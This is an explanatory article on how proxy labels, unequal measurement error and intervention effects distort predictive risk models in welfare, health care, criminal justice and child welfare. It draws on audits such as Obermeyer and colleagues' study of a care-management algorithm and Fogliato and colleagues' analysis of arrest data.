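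Wrongful refusals could distort that figure in either direction. Suppose staff refuse 5 per cent of requests in the random sample and 14.5 per cent of flagged requests, a ratio of 2.9. Suppose also that they catch all fraud but wrongly refuse 3 per cent of honest requests in both groups. By the error formula, the true fraud rates are about 2.1 and 11.9 per cent, so flagged requests are nearly six times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly selected ones. A constant false positive rate therefore makes the model look worse than it is. But if wrongful refusals mostly affect the kinds of people the model flags, such as those with complicated circumstances, the model will look better than it is.

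DWP found that the model and the staff disagreed more about some groups than others. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse a flagged request from the older group. The department saw minimal concerns of discrimination but decided to retrain the model. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the retraining had not yet happened in April 2026, and that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. Comparing flags with refusals can expose groups that the model flags too readily by the staff's standards, but not cases in which the staff were wrong. Retraining on staff decisions would teach the model the same mistakes.

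### False negatives: strokes that nobody diagnoses

When medical records serve as a proxy for stroke, many of the errors are strokes that were never recorded. If doctors missed 40 per cent of strokes among all kinds of patients (β = 0.4) and diagnosed none that hadn't happened (α = 0), every predicted risk would be 60 per cent of the true one. Patients would still be ranked in the same order, and a patient with twice another's risk would still have twice the score.

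Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that a model trained on recorded strokes partly predicts who seeks care. If so, the errors are unlikely to be so regular. For example, a past cancer screening may identify someone who goes to the doctor when something feels wrong, even though it doesn't cause strokes. The model may therefore give this person a higher score than someone with the same health who doesn't go. Past visits also determine what is in X, so the model has plenty of information to predict whether a stroke would be recorded.

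This is feature-dependent error, and it requires a separate α(x) and β(x) for each kind of person:

η(x) = α(x) + (1 − α(x) − β(x)) · η*(x).

Anna and Ben are hypothetical patients, and we again assume no false diagnoses. Anna seldom sees a doctor. Her true risk of a stroke is 0.3, but among people like her 60 per cent of strokes go unrecorded, so her predicted risk is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Ben goes to the doctor often. His true risk is 0.2, and only 10 per cent of strokes among people like him go unrecorded, so his predicted risk is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The model ranks Ben above Anna, although her true risk is higher.

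No single cut-off can correct this, because a cut-off of 0.15 corresponds to a true risk of about 0.17 among people like Ben and 0.375 among people like Anna. The hospital would have to know both miss rates and either set a cut-off for each group or correct the scores before comparing them.

Feature-dependent error doesn't always reverse a ranking. If Anna had the 10 per cent miss rate and Ben the 60 per cent rate, their scores would be 0.27 and 0.08. The order would be right, but the gap would look almost twice as large as it is. Error rates can also vary without changing which formula applies. If some doctors recognise strokes better than others, but the quality of a patient's doctor is unrelated to the patient's recorded features, the differences average out and the simpler formula still holds.

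Researchers can rarely measure such differences directly, but strokes are partly an exception. Philip and Ozkaya (2024) point out in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* that researchers can infer afterwards whether a patient had a stroke, even if the first diagnosis was wrong. In data from Florida, they found that emergency departments were about twice as likely to miss strokes in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. This is strong evidence against a constant false negative rate for stroke diagnoses, even among people who have already reached a hospital.

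In their mathematical paper, Guerdan and colleagues nevertheless assume that error rates are constant within each treatment so that they can concentrate on the effects of treatment. They note that their method can be combined with others that let the error rates vary. The stroke example suggests that a user of the simple formula could check whether anything in X also affects a person's chance of getting into the records.

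### A proxy for something else

If a hospital could diagnose every stroke, its records would match the target outcome. But perfect records don't solve the problem when the proxy measures something other than the target. A welfare department that found every inaccuracy in every claim would still not know which claimants had meant to deceive it, and perfect billing records would still measure cost rather than medical need.

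Coston asks whether an algorithm predicts "a different quantity than what we intend". In hiring, developers want to predict who would do well in the job, but they often use past hiring decisions as the label. Amazon's recruiting algorithm, one of Coston's examples, penalised applications from women's colleges. A model that reproduced every past hiring decision would learn the recruiters' preferences rather than the applicants' ability.

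One can calculate α and β for any two yes-or-no variables, even if they measure different things, but the values may describe little beyond the group they came from. Coston mentions a tool that is meant to diagnose depression but may really be identifying people with chronic pain. Suppose it detects chronic pain perfectly. In a general practice where 20 per cent of patients without depression and 60 per cent of patients with depression have chronic pain, the tool has α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 as a measure of depression. In a pain clinic, where every patient has chronic pain, it has α = 1 and β = 0. The tool has not changed, but using the general practice's error rates to correct its results in the clinic would produce nonsense. A doctor also could not learn from these error rates that a patient needs treatment for pain.

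An ordinary faulty test can also have different error rates in different places, so there is no sharp boundary between measuring something badly and measuring something else. The distinction also depends on what the decision-makers want. If a department wants to correct every overpayment, whatever caused it, then "receiving the wrong amount" is close to the target outcome. It becomes a proxy for fraud once the department treats flagged people as suspected fraudsters. Value-added scores combine both problems, since a score may be a noisy estimate of test gains, and test gains are only part of what a school wants from a teacher.

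Some targets may have no single true value against which to count errors. For subjective tasks such as labelling hate speech, a second version of Chew and colleagues' model lets each annotator have a different true label. Two annotators who disagree about whether a comment is hateful may then both be reporting their own views correctly. A developer could calculate α and β for one annotator by treating the other's answers as Y*, but the results would measure how much the two disagree, and swapping their roles would give different numbers.

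## Unequal errors and unfair decisions in health care and criminal justice

In the stroke example, the model ranked Anna below Ben because doctors missed more strokes among people like her. If most people like Anna belong to one racial group, the same errors put the whole group at a disadvantage.

Suppose a hospital serves two groups, A and B. Its proxy has a false positive rate α of 0.1 in both, but it misses 20 per cent of real cases in group A (β = 0.2) and 50 per cent in group B (β = 0.5). For a patient with true risk η*, the error formula gives a probability of a positive record of 0.1 + 0.7 · η* in group A and 0.1 + 0.4 · η* in group B. If the hospital enrols everyone with a score of at least 0.45, people in group A qualify with a true risk of 0.5 or more, but people in group B need a true risk of at least 0.875.

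The table shows the effect when each group has 300 members, 100 at each of three levels of true risk.

| True risk | Score in group A | Score in group B | Whom the hospital enrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Nobody |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.34 | Group A only |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.46 | Both groups |

The two groups have identical needs, but the hospital enrols 200 people from group A and 100 from group B.

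The model can produce this gap only if its features distinguish the groups, so deleting race from the data is not enough if past costs or home addresses reveal much the same thing. In experiments on several data sets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels for a disadvantaged group consistently made the model worse for that group, and the resulting unfairness was greatest where other features strongly predicted group membership. Even with fairly weak label bias, the disadvantaged group could be better off if developers left it out of the training data. In the hypothetical hospital, for example, a model trained only on group A would give members of group B the scores in the group A column, so the hospital would treat people with the same true risk alike.

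Whether missed cases hurt a group depends on what the decision does. A patient whose score is too low loses a nurse's help, while a defendant whose score is too low may be released. When a high score leads to punishment or investigation, false positives harm the group. If a group had α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the cut-off of 0.45 would flag members whose true risk is 0.3 or higher.

### The care management audit

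Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of gap in the care management model they audited. Researchers usually have to study commercial models from the outside, but a large academic hospital gave them the model's inputs and scores, along with patients' later costs and medical records. Their sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The audit does not name the developer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum.

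The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider them for the programme.

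Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. Earlier medical studies suggest that the difference in blood sugar control would mean a 30 per cent difference in mortality. Obermeyer and colleagues also ruled out a large effect of the programme itself on these health measures.

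The cost predictions, however, were about equally accurate for both groups. Black patients in the top 5 per cent of scores later cost an average of $35,541, and White patients $34,059. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients' costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialist visits but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Any model that predicted these costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

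Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty still keeps some patients from care, for example because they have no transport or can't leave work. They also point to mistrust and to how doctors treat Black patients. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

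To estimate how the bias affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They compared White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

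The 46.5 per cent figure measures the gap in health and does not predict what a better model would achieve. The simulation used each patient's actual health in the year after the prediction, which no model could know in advance. It also considered only replacing White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, although some White patients below the cut-off may have been sicker than people above it.

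### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

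| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients was almost twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total costs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference and might see little reason to prefer one label.

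The right label depends on what the hospital wants from the programme. If it wants to save money, predicted costs are a reasonable choice, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on primary care. That is an argument for using avoidable costs as the label, even though the model trained on chronic conditions selected more Black patients.

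Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection within each band of scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily account for the difference. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9 per cent would have been Black.

After the audit, the developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined health and costs, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was a trial, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe putting such improvements into use only as a goal.

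The day after publication, New York's financial and health departments asked UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The case has since influenced advice on documenting data. In December 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommended that anyone who publishes a health data set identify labels at high risk of bias, including proxies, such as cost used as a proxy for need.

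Later researchers have often reused the audit's public data, a synthetic version of the hospital's records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, compared the same three labels by measuring how easily a model learns each one for each racial group. The study needed only 1,024 patients, and the racial difference among high-risk patients disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. The method could help developers with few records, but the result does not independently confirm the audit, because the data come from the same hospital. The developer's national analysis confirms the audit much more strongly.

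### The yardstick is also a proxy

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. As with strokes, a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and Black patients in the audit made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in need was larger than the audit found. Laboratory results are less affected because they don't require a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

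Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, fitted a statistical model to the audit's public data. They treated health as an unobserved quantity that affects eight recorded measures, including costs, chronic conditions and blood tests, and estimated whether each measure tended to be higher for one racial group at the same level of health. Costs were 21.9 per cent higher for White patients, which agrees with the audit.

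The number of chronic conditions also differed strongly by race at the same estimated level of health. The direction is less clear, because the paper's text and table caption give opposite meanings for the signs. If the text is right, White patients had more recorded conditions than equally healthy Black patients. This reading fits the patients' average blood sugar and kidney results, and would mean a model trained on chronic conditions still underestimates Black patients' need.

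### Arrest as a proxy for violent crime

Courts and prisons in Britain and many other countries commonly use risk assessment tools that predict re-arrest, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). A frequent concern is that police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same behaviour, so re-arrest exaggerates the risk from Black defendants. Ample evidence shows unequal arrest risks for drug and traffic offences, where police have wide discretion over whom to stop.

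Researchers often checked risk tools against arrests for violent crime because these seemed less affected by racial bias than other arrests. Police have less discretion when someone reports an assault, and the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether those arrests are an unbiased record of violence.

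They used reports that police agencies in 16 American states submitted to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. To keep the comparison simple, they selected incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
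| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Contrary to the common expectation, police arrested White offenders more often in every category, although the differences for rape and murder were small.

Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Tennessee, police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Memphis, however, accounted for 51 per cent of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5 per cent of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. But in South Carolina, large gaps remained both in the main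 cities and outside them.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents may be less willing to help police they distrust. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute, and the data can't separate these causes.

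They then compared incidents with similar circumstances, adjusting for factors such as injuries, weapons, and whether the victim knew the offender. White offenders' odds of arrest were about 27 per cent higher for robbery and only 3 to 4 per cent higher for the two kinds of assault. There was no statistically significant difference for rape or murder.

The estimated racial difference changed in size, and sometimes in direction, when Fogliato and colleagues changed the mix of incidents. When the victim was White, White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. When the victim was Black, the difference was weaker or reversed, and in cases of rape and simple assault police were more likely to arrest Black offenders. In line with the common expectation, an earlier study they discuss found that when Black and White people committed a violent crime together, police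 were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. A single correction for race would therefore not fix the arrest data.

The study has important gaps. It includes only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations. It also treats every arrest as correct, so it does not measure wrongful arrests, which are false positives in the proxy.

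An arrest rate per crime also differs from the false negative rate of a re-arrest label. A risk tool predicts whether police will arrest a person at least once during some period, and each further offence adds another chance of arrest. Suppose the average rates for simple assault apply to everyone and the outcomes are independent. Someone who commits one assault then has a 74 per cent chance of avoiding arrest in Memphis and a 46 per cent chance in Nashville. For someone who commits three, the chances fall to 41 per cent in Memphis and 10 per cent in Nashville. The proxy false negative rate β therefore depends on how often people offend. Fogliato and colleagues could not measure this because the data do not identify offenders across incidents.

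A tool trained on re-arrests in Tennessee would probably underestimate violent reoffending in Memphis. Since 89 per cent of the city's recorded offenders in simple assault cases were Black, the tool could underestimate Black defendants' risk, whereas the common concern is that such tools overestimate it. The tool could also underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose, because so few reported rapes lead to an arrest.

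These findings do not settle the argument about risk tools that predict re-arrest for any crime. The best-known example is COMPAS, used in Broward County, Florida. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates that recorded recidivism in the COMPAS data is 12 to 19 per cent higher for Black people than for otherwise similar White people. The paper describes biased arrests as a likely cause but says the evidence is not conclusive.

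*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) emphasises people's circumstances instead. Among people COMPAS rated low-risk, re-arrest differed by race, but return to custody without a new offence did not. The paper attributes the difference to conditions missing from the data and suggests more support after release. But the data also omit local policing, which could affect re-arrest without affecting other returns to custody. The result could therefore reflect differences in behaviour, policing, or both.

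### Passing a fairness test on the wrong outcome

Most fairness tests, like ordinary accuracy tests, compare a model's predictions with the proxy. Calibration, a common fairness test, checks whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. The hypothetical hospital's model passes this test on the proxy, since a score of 0.46 means a 46 per cent chance of a positive record in either group. But that score corresponds to a true risk of 0.9 in group B and only about 0.51 in group A. If α and β were the same in both groups, equal scores would imply equal true risks, and the model would also pass the test on the true outcome.

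A test can even suggest bias in the wrong direction. Of the people whom the hospital enrols, 75 per cent of the 200 from group A and 90 per cent of the 100 from group B have the target outcome, so the hospital is too strict with group B. But 125 of those from group A (62.5 per cent) and 46 of those from group B (46 per cent) have a positive record, so an auditor might conclude that the hospital is too generous to group B.

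Some tests don't use the label. Statistical parity, for example, compares only the share of each group that the organisation selects, so errors in the proxy can't affect the comparison. But equal shares are a sensible goal only if the groups have similar needs. In the care management audit, Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off for enrolment. A parity test could have suggested that the model favoured Black patients, even though it underestimated their need.

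Boeschoten and colleagues showed that correcting a model for race may not help if the correction uses the proxy. They built a model that approximately reproduced the commercial risk scores. They then included race when fitting the model but made predictions as if every patient were Black, so race itself could not change anyone's score. The racial gap in chronic conditions at a given score narrowed only slightly.

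Scores based on an estimate of unobserved health reduced the gap much further. Part of this improvement followed from the design, because chronic conditions were among the eight measures used to estimate health. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the cost-based correction failed than that the new score measured need accurately.

The same weakness affects claims that crime prediction tools are objective. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* notes that evaluators often accept a tool because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. If police are more likely to arrest one of them for the same behaviour, they have different histories despite their identical records, and their chances of a future arrest also differ.

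Whether a proxy can support conclusions about fairness on the true outcome depends on how the proxy label arose. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) study this using causal diagrams.

### When more information makes the model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that when a label is a proxy, adding a feature to a model can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the target outcome worse. Developers often take this risk by including every feature they have, on the assumption that the model can ignore the useless ones.

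Their main example is the neighbourhood where a person lives. Suppose police make an arrest for one in two offences in a heavily policed area and one in four elsewhere. If one person from each area has two past arrests, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If past behaviour is only a partial guide, we might expect both to move halfway towards an average of six in the next period. We would then expect the person in the heavily policed area to commit five offences and be arrested 2.5 times, and the other to commit seven and be arrested 1.75 times. A model that knows the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the person who is likely to commit fewer offences.

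The general result concerns a small model that uses features X and a larger one that also uses a feature W. Among people with the same X, the small model gives everyone the same score, which is the average of the scores they would get from the larger model. Adding W therefore moves some people up and others down. If S is the larger model's score, the resulting change in mean squared error on the target outcome is

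Var(S | X) − 2 · Cov(S, Y* | X).

The variance is never negative, so the error can fall only if S and Y* are positively related among people with the same X. If W raises the proxy and lowers the target outcome, the larger model shifts people's predictions in the wrong direction, and its error on the target must increase. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore recommend excluding a feature if it is related to the proxy and the target in opposite directions when the other features are held constant.

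The formula also shows that including a feature can make predictions less accurate when both relations have the same sign. Suppose that, with X held fixed, one more unit of W raises the expected proxy by b and the expected target by b*. If these relations are linear, including W reduces the squared error only if b* is more than half of b. Including a feature that raises the chance of arrest by 10 percentage points but the chance of crime by only 3 would therefore make predictions of crime less accurate.

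Developers can estimate b from their data, but not b*, because it involves the unrecorded target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated new crimes under different assumptions about the district's influence. The smaller model was better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, while the larger model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to do so. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

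The result also applies to places where police make few arrests. Police make arrests less often in Memphis than in Nashville, so of two people with the same record of simple assaults, the one from Memphis has probably committed more. A model that included the city might still predict fewer arrests for the Memphis resident because of the lower arrest rate there. Leaving the city out would avoid this mistake, but it would not identify the Memphis resident as the greater risk.

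Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs in the care management data. The larger model used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The data also included a measure of future health, so they could check how well each model identified high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model identified more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients. An organisation that has only a cost label may therefore improve its selection by dropping features that mainly predict spending.

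The actuarial firm Milliman similarly excludes past costs from its MARA risk models. It reasons that poor care can lead to excessive use of services, which a model that included past costs could wrongly count as illness.

Dropping a feature is harder when the input is text, because clues about a person's group may appear throughout it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) found that embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, can encode gender even after developers remove explicit references to it, and that models trained on them can reproduce the bias in their labels. It proposes scoring each text on criteria that experts have chosen for their relevance to the target outcome, and training the model on those scores instead. The experts then have to judge which criteria matter for the target itself, since a criterion that predicts only the biased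 label would reintroduce the bias.

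## When the decision itself changes the outcome

The error formula assigns each kind of person a single true risk, η*(x). But in care management, bail and child welfare, a person has one risk if the organisation acts and another if it doesn't. Past records mix the two in proportions that depend on earlier decisions. This mixing can make a model misleading even when the proxy is perfect, so we can start by assuming that the recorded outcome is the target outcome.

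### Help that works can look unnecessary

Clara and Dan are hypothetical patients whom a hospital is considering for care management. The outcome is an emergency admission within a year. Among patients like Clara, 60 per cent have an emergency admission without the programme and 20 per cent with it. Among patients like Dan, 30 per cent do either way. Doctors know that the programme suits patients like Clara and have enrolled 90 per cent of them, so the records show an admission rate of

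0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A model trained on these records gives Clara a score of 0.24 and Dan a score of 0.3. If the hospital enrols the patients with the highest scores, it will take Dan, whom the programme doesn't help, and turn Clara away. The table shows what happens if there are 100 patients of each kind and 100 places.

| Who gets the places | Admissions, patients like Clara | Admissions, patients like Dan | Total |
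|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice (90 like Clara, 10 like Dan) | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Highest scores (100 like Dan) | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Highest risk without the programme (100 like Clara) | 20 | 30 | 50 |

This is an intervention effect. The score of 0.24 is correct as long as doctors keep enrolling 90 per cent of patients like Clara. It will also pass a test on held-back records, because the same doctors treated those patients. The forecast fails once the hospital uses it to change who gets a place. Retraining would reveal the mistake a year late. With nobody like Clara enrolled, the new records would show a risk of 0.6, and the hospital would enrol such patients again until their scores fell.

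Changes in practice can also make risk scores too high. Liu and colleagues discuss "zombie predictions", a term Koepke and Robinson used for scores that do not account for recent reforms. If a county introduces services that reduce re-arrests, a model trained on defendants released before the change will overestimate the risk of those released after it.

### Help for those at risk, chances for those who are safe

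The risk a model should predict depends on whether the organisation is offering help or an opportunity. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two policy problems. In *selective intervention*, an organisation helps people who are at high risk without its help, so it needs to know P(Y*₀ = 1 | X = x). The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child welfare model used in Pennsylvania, wanted to assess this "latent risk" of maltreatment before the county intervenes. In *selective opportunity*, an organisation grants an opportunity, such as a bank loan or release by a court, to people who are at low risk if they get it, so it needs to know P(Y*₁ = 1 | X = x).

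Suppose a third patient, Emma, has a risk of 0.7 with or without the programme. A hospital that helps the patients at greatest risk without the programme would enrol Emma first, then Clara, then Dan. If it instead treated places as an opportunity for the patients most likely to do well in the programme, the order would be Clara, Dan, Emma.

Emma's case also shows a weakness of giving help to the riskiest people, since the programme does nothing for her. Liu and colleagues describe the alternative of ranking people by the expected effect of the help. Clara would then come first, with an effect of 0.4, and the others would tie at zero. This approach requires estimates of both potential outcomes, and it may conflict with a duty to those in greatest need. Child welfare agencies, for example, are supposed to respond to every child in serious danger. How much benefit an organisation gives up by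 ranking on need depends on how closely need and benefit are correlated.

The same score may also inform decisions with very different effects. American courts use predictions of failure to appear when deciding on both detention and supervised release, which may mean counselling in one county and electronic monitoring in another. Detention largely prevents new offences while it lasts. The evidence on supervised release is mixed, and closer surveillance can reveal more violations of its conditions. A judge therefore can't tell from a high score whether supervision would help.

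### People whose outcomes are missing

A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) writes the recorded outcome as Y = D · Y*, where D is 1 if the bank made the loan and Y* is 1 if the applicant would default on it. A recorded 0 can therefore mean either that a borrower repaid or that the applicant never had a loan.

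Suppose judges detain 80 of 100 defendants who face a certain charge, and police re-arrest 8 of the 20 who are released. The re-arrest rate among released defendants is 40 per cent. But if the training data count every detained defendant as not re-arrested, the rate appears to be 8 per cent, and a model will treat the charge as a sign of low risk. Leaving the detained defendants out of the data avoids this mistake, but the court still has to assume that those 80 would have behaved like the other 20 if released.

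Selection bias arises when the people with recorded outcomes differ from the people the model will score. Suppose 99 per cent of a bank's past borrowers were salaried and the rest were self-employed. Its model predicts correctly for 95 per cent of salaried borrowers but only 60 per cent of self-employed ones. Tested on past loans, the model will be about 95 per cent accurate. If half of the next applicants are self-employed, its accuracy will fall to 77.5 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues report a similar pattern in criminal justice, where models of re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges had often denied bail. The bank can at least detect the imbalance, because it records how applicants earn their living, and it can give self-employed borrowers more weight.

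Confounding is harder to correct because the reason for the past decisions is missing from the data. In the earlier example, judges release defendants only if a relative offers them a home, and the data don't include those offers. Suppose half of the defendants with a certain record have an offer and a re-arrest risk of 0.1 if released, while the other half have no offer and a risk of 0.5. A model trained on the released defendants will give everyone with that record a score of 0.1, although their average risk is 0.3. Training on ten times as many cases would produce the same score, and no one could detect the error from the data alone.

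### Risk scores for child welfare calls

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) examined how much intervention effects matter in practice, using more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. A screener decides whether to "screen in" each call, which opens an investigation, or to screen it out. The data contained over 1,000 features per call, including the allegations, the screener's ratings of risk and danger, and county records on everyone involved.

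The outcome was whether someone referred the child to the hotline again within six months. Earlier models had predicted whether the county would place the child outside the home. But placement can only follow an investigation, so placement records can't show the risk a child would face without an investigation.

Coston and colleagues trained two models. The *observational* model learned from all calls, as in ordinary practice. The *counterfactual* model learned only from calls that had been screened out, to estimate the risk of re-referral without an investigation.

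Testing the models was as difficult as training them. A test against all recorded outcomes penalises the counterfactual model whenever an investigation helped, because the family had a high score but no second referral. A test on screened-out calls alone doesn't show how either model performs on investigated families, who tend to have longer histories with the agency. Coston and colleagues therefore used *doubly robust* estimation, which combines a prediction for every case with a correction from the untreated ones. The estimated average risk without an investigation is

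(1/n) · Σ [ŝ₀(xᵢ) + (1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − π(xᵢ)) · (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(xᵢ))],

where ŝ₀(x) is the predicted risk without an investigation and π(x) is the probability of an investigation. The second term is zero for investigated cases. For the rest, it is the prediction error, multiplied by a weight that is larger if similar cases usually led to an investigation.

The same formula works for the 100 patients like Clara, of whom 10 stayed outside the programme. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If the model wrongly predicts a risk of 0.5 for each patient and 6 of the 10 have an emergency admission, the errors add up to 6 − 5 = 1. The estimate is (100 × 0.5 + 10 × 1)/100 = 0.6, which is correct. In large samples, the method gives the right answer if either the predicted risks or the probabilities of treatment are right.

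Coston and colleagues first tried this on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew both potential outcomes. The average risk without treatment was 0.40, but treatment cut each person's risk to a tenth of its untreated level, so the recorded rate was only 0.17. The observational model scored better on the ordinary test, even though the counterfactual model was better at predicting risk without treatment. The doubly robust test gave results closest to the truth.

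The results on real calls followed the same pattern. The observational model looked better when tested against all recorded outcomes, and the two models looked about equally good on screened-out calls. According to the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model was better, and the observational model underestimated how risky cases would be without an investigation.

Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. They expected children placed outside the home to have the highest risk, followed by families offered services, other investigated families, and those screened out. The counterfactual scores followed this order, but the observational model classified more cases as high-risk among the screened-out calls than in any other group.

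The agency was investigating about half of all calls. If it had picked the half with the highest counterfactual scores, it would have included 73 per cent of the cases that led to placement. The observational model would have included about 50 per cent, no better than if the agency had picked calls at random. Coston and colleagues also calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. For placement after an investigation, the AUC was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for the observational one, where 0.5 is chance.

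This is good evidence that the observational model was unsuitable for screening, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model was suitable, since an AUC of 0.62 is modest and the comparison assumes that social workers judged risk well. Re-referral is also a proxy for harm, because someone has to notice a problem and call again.

### Fairness tests that penalise successful help

Coston and colleagues use a tutoring example to show that intervention effects can also make a fairness test misleading. Suppose a model perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring takes place during girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every student with a tutor passes.

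Suppose 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail without help, and the model flags exactly those students. Fifteen of the flagged boys get a tutor and pass, but none of the girls are tutored. Those 15 boys are recorded as false positives, so the false positive rate is 16 per cent for boys (15 of the 95 who pass) and zero for girls. The gap arises because the tutoring was unfair to girls, but an auditor might conclude that the model is unfair to boys.

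Correcting such a model can add to the unfairness. In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, one group received treatment more often than the other, although their risks without treatment were the same. They applied a standard method that adjusts scores until error rates, measured against recorded outcomes, are equal in both groups. One of these rates is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1 among people who have the bad outcome. Measured against outcomes without treatment, this rate was 0.50 in both groups before the adjustment. It rose to 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the other, which means the method lowered at-risk people's scores most in the group that was already getting less help.

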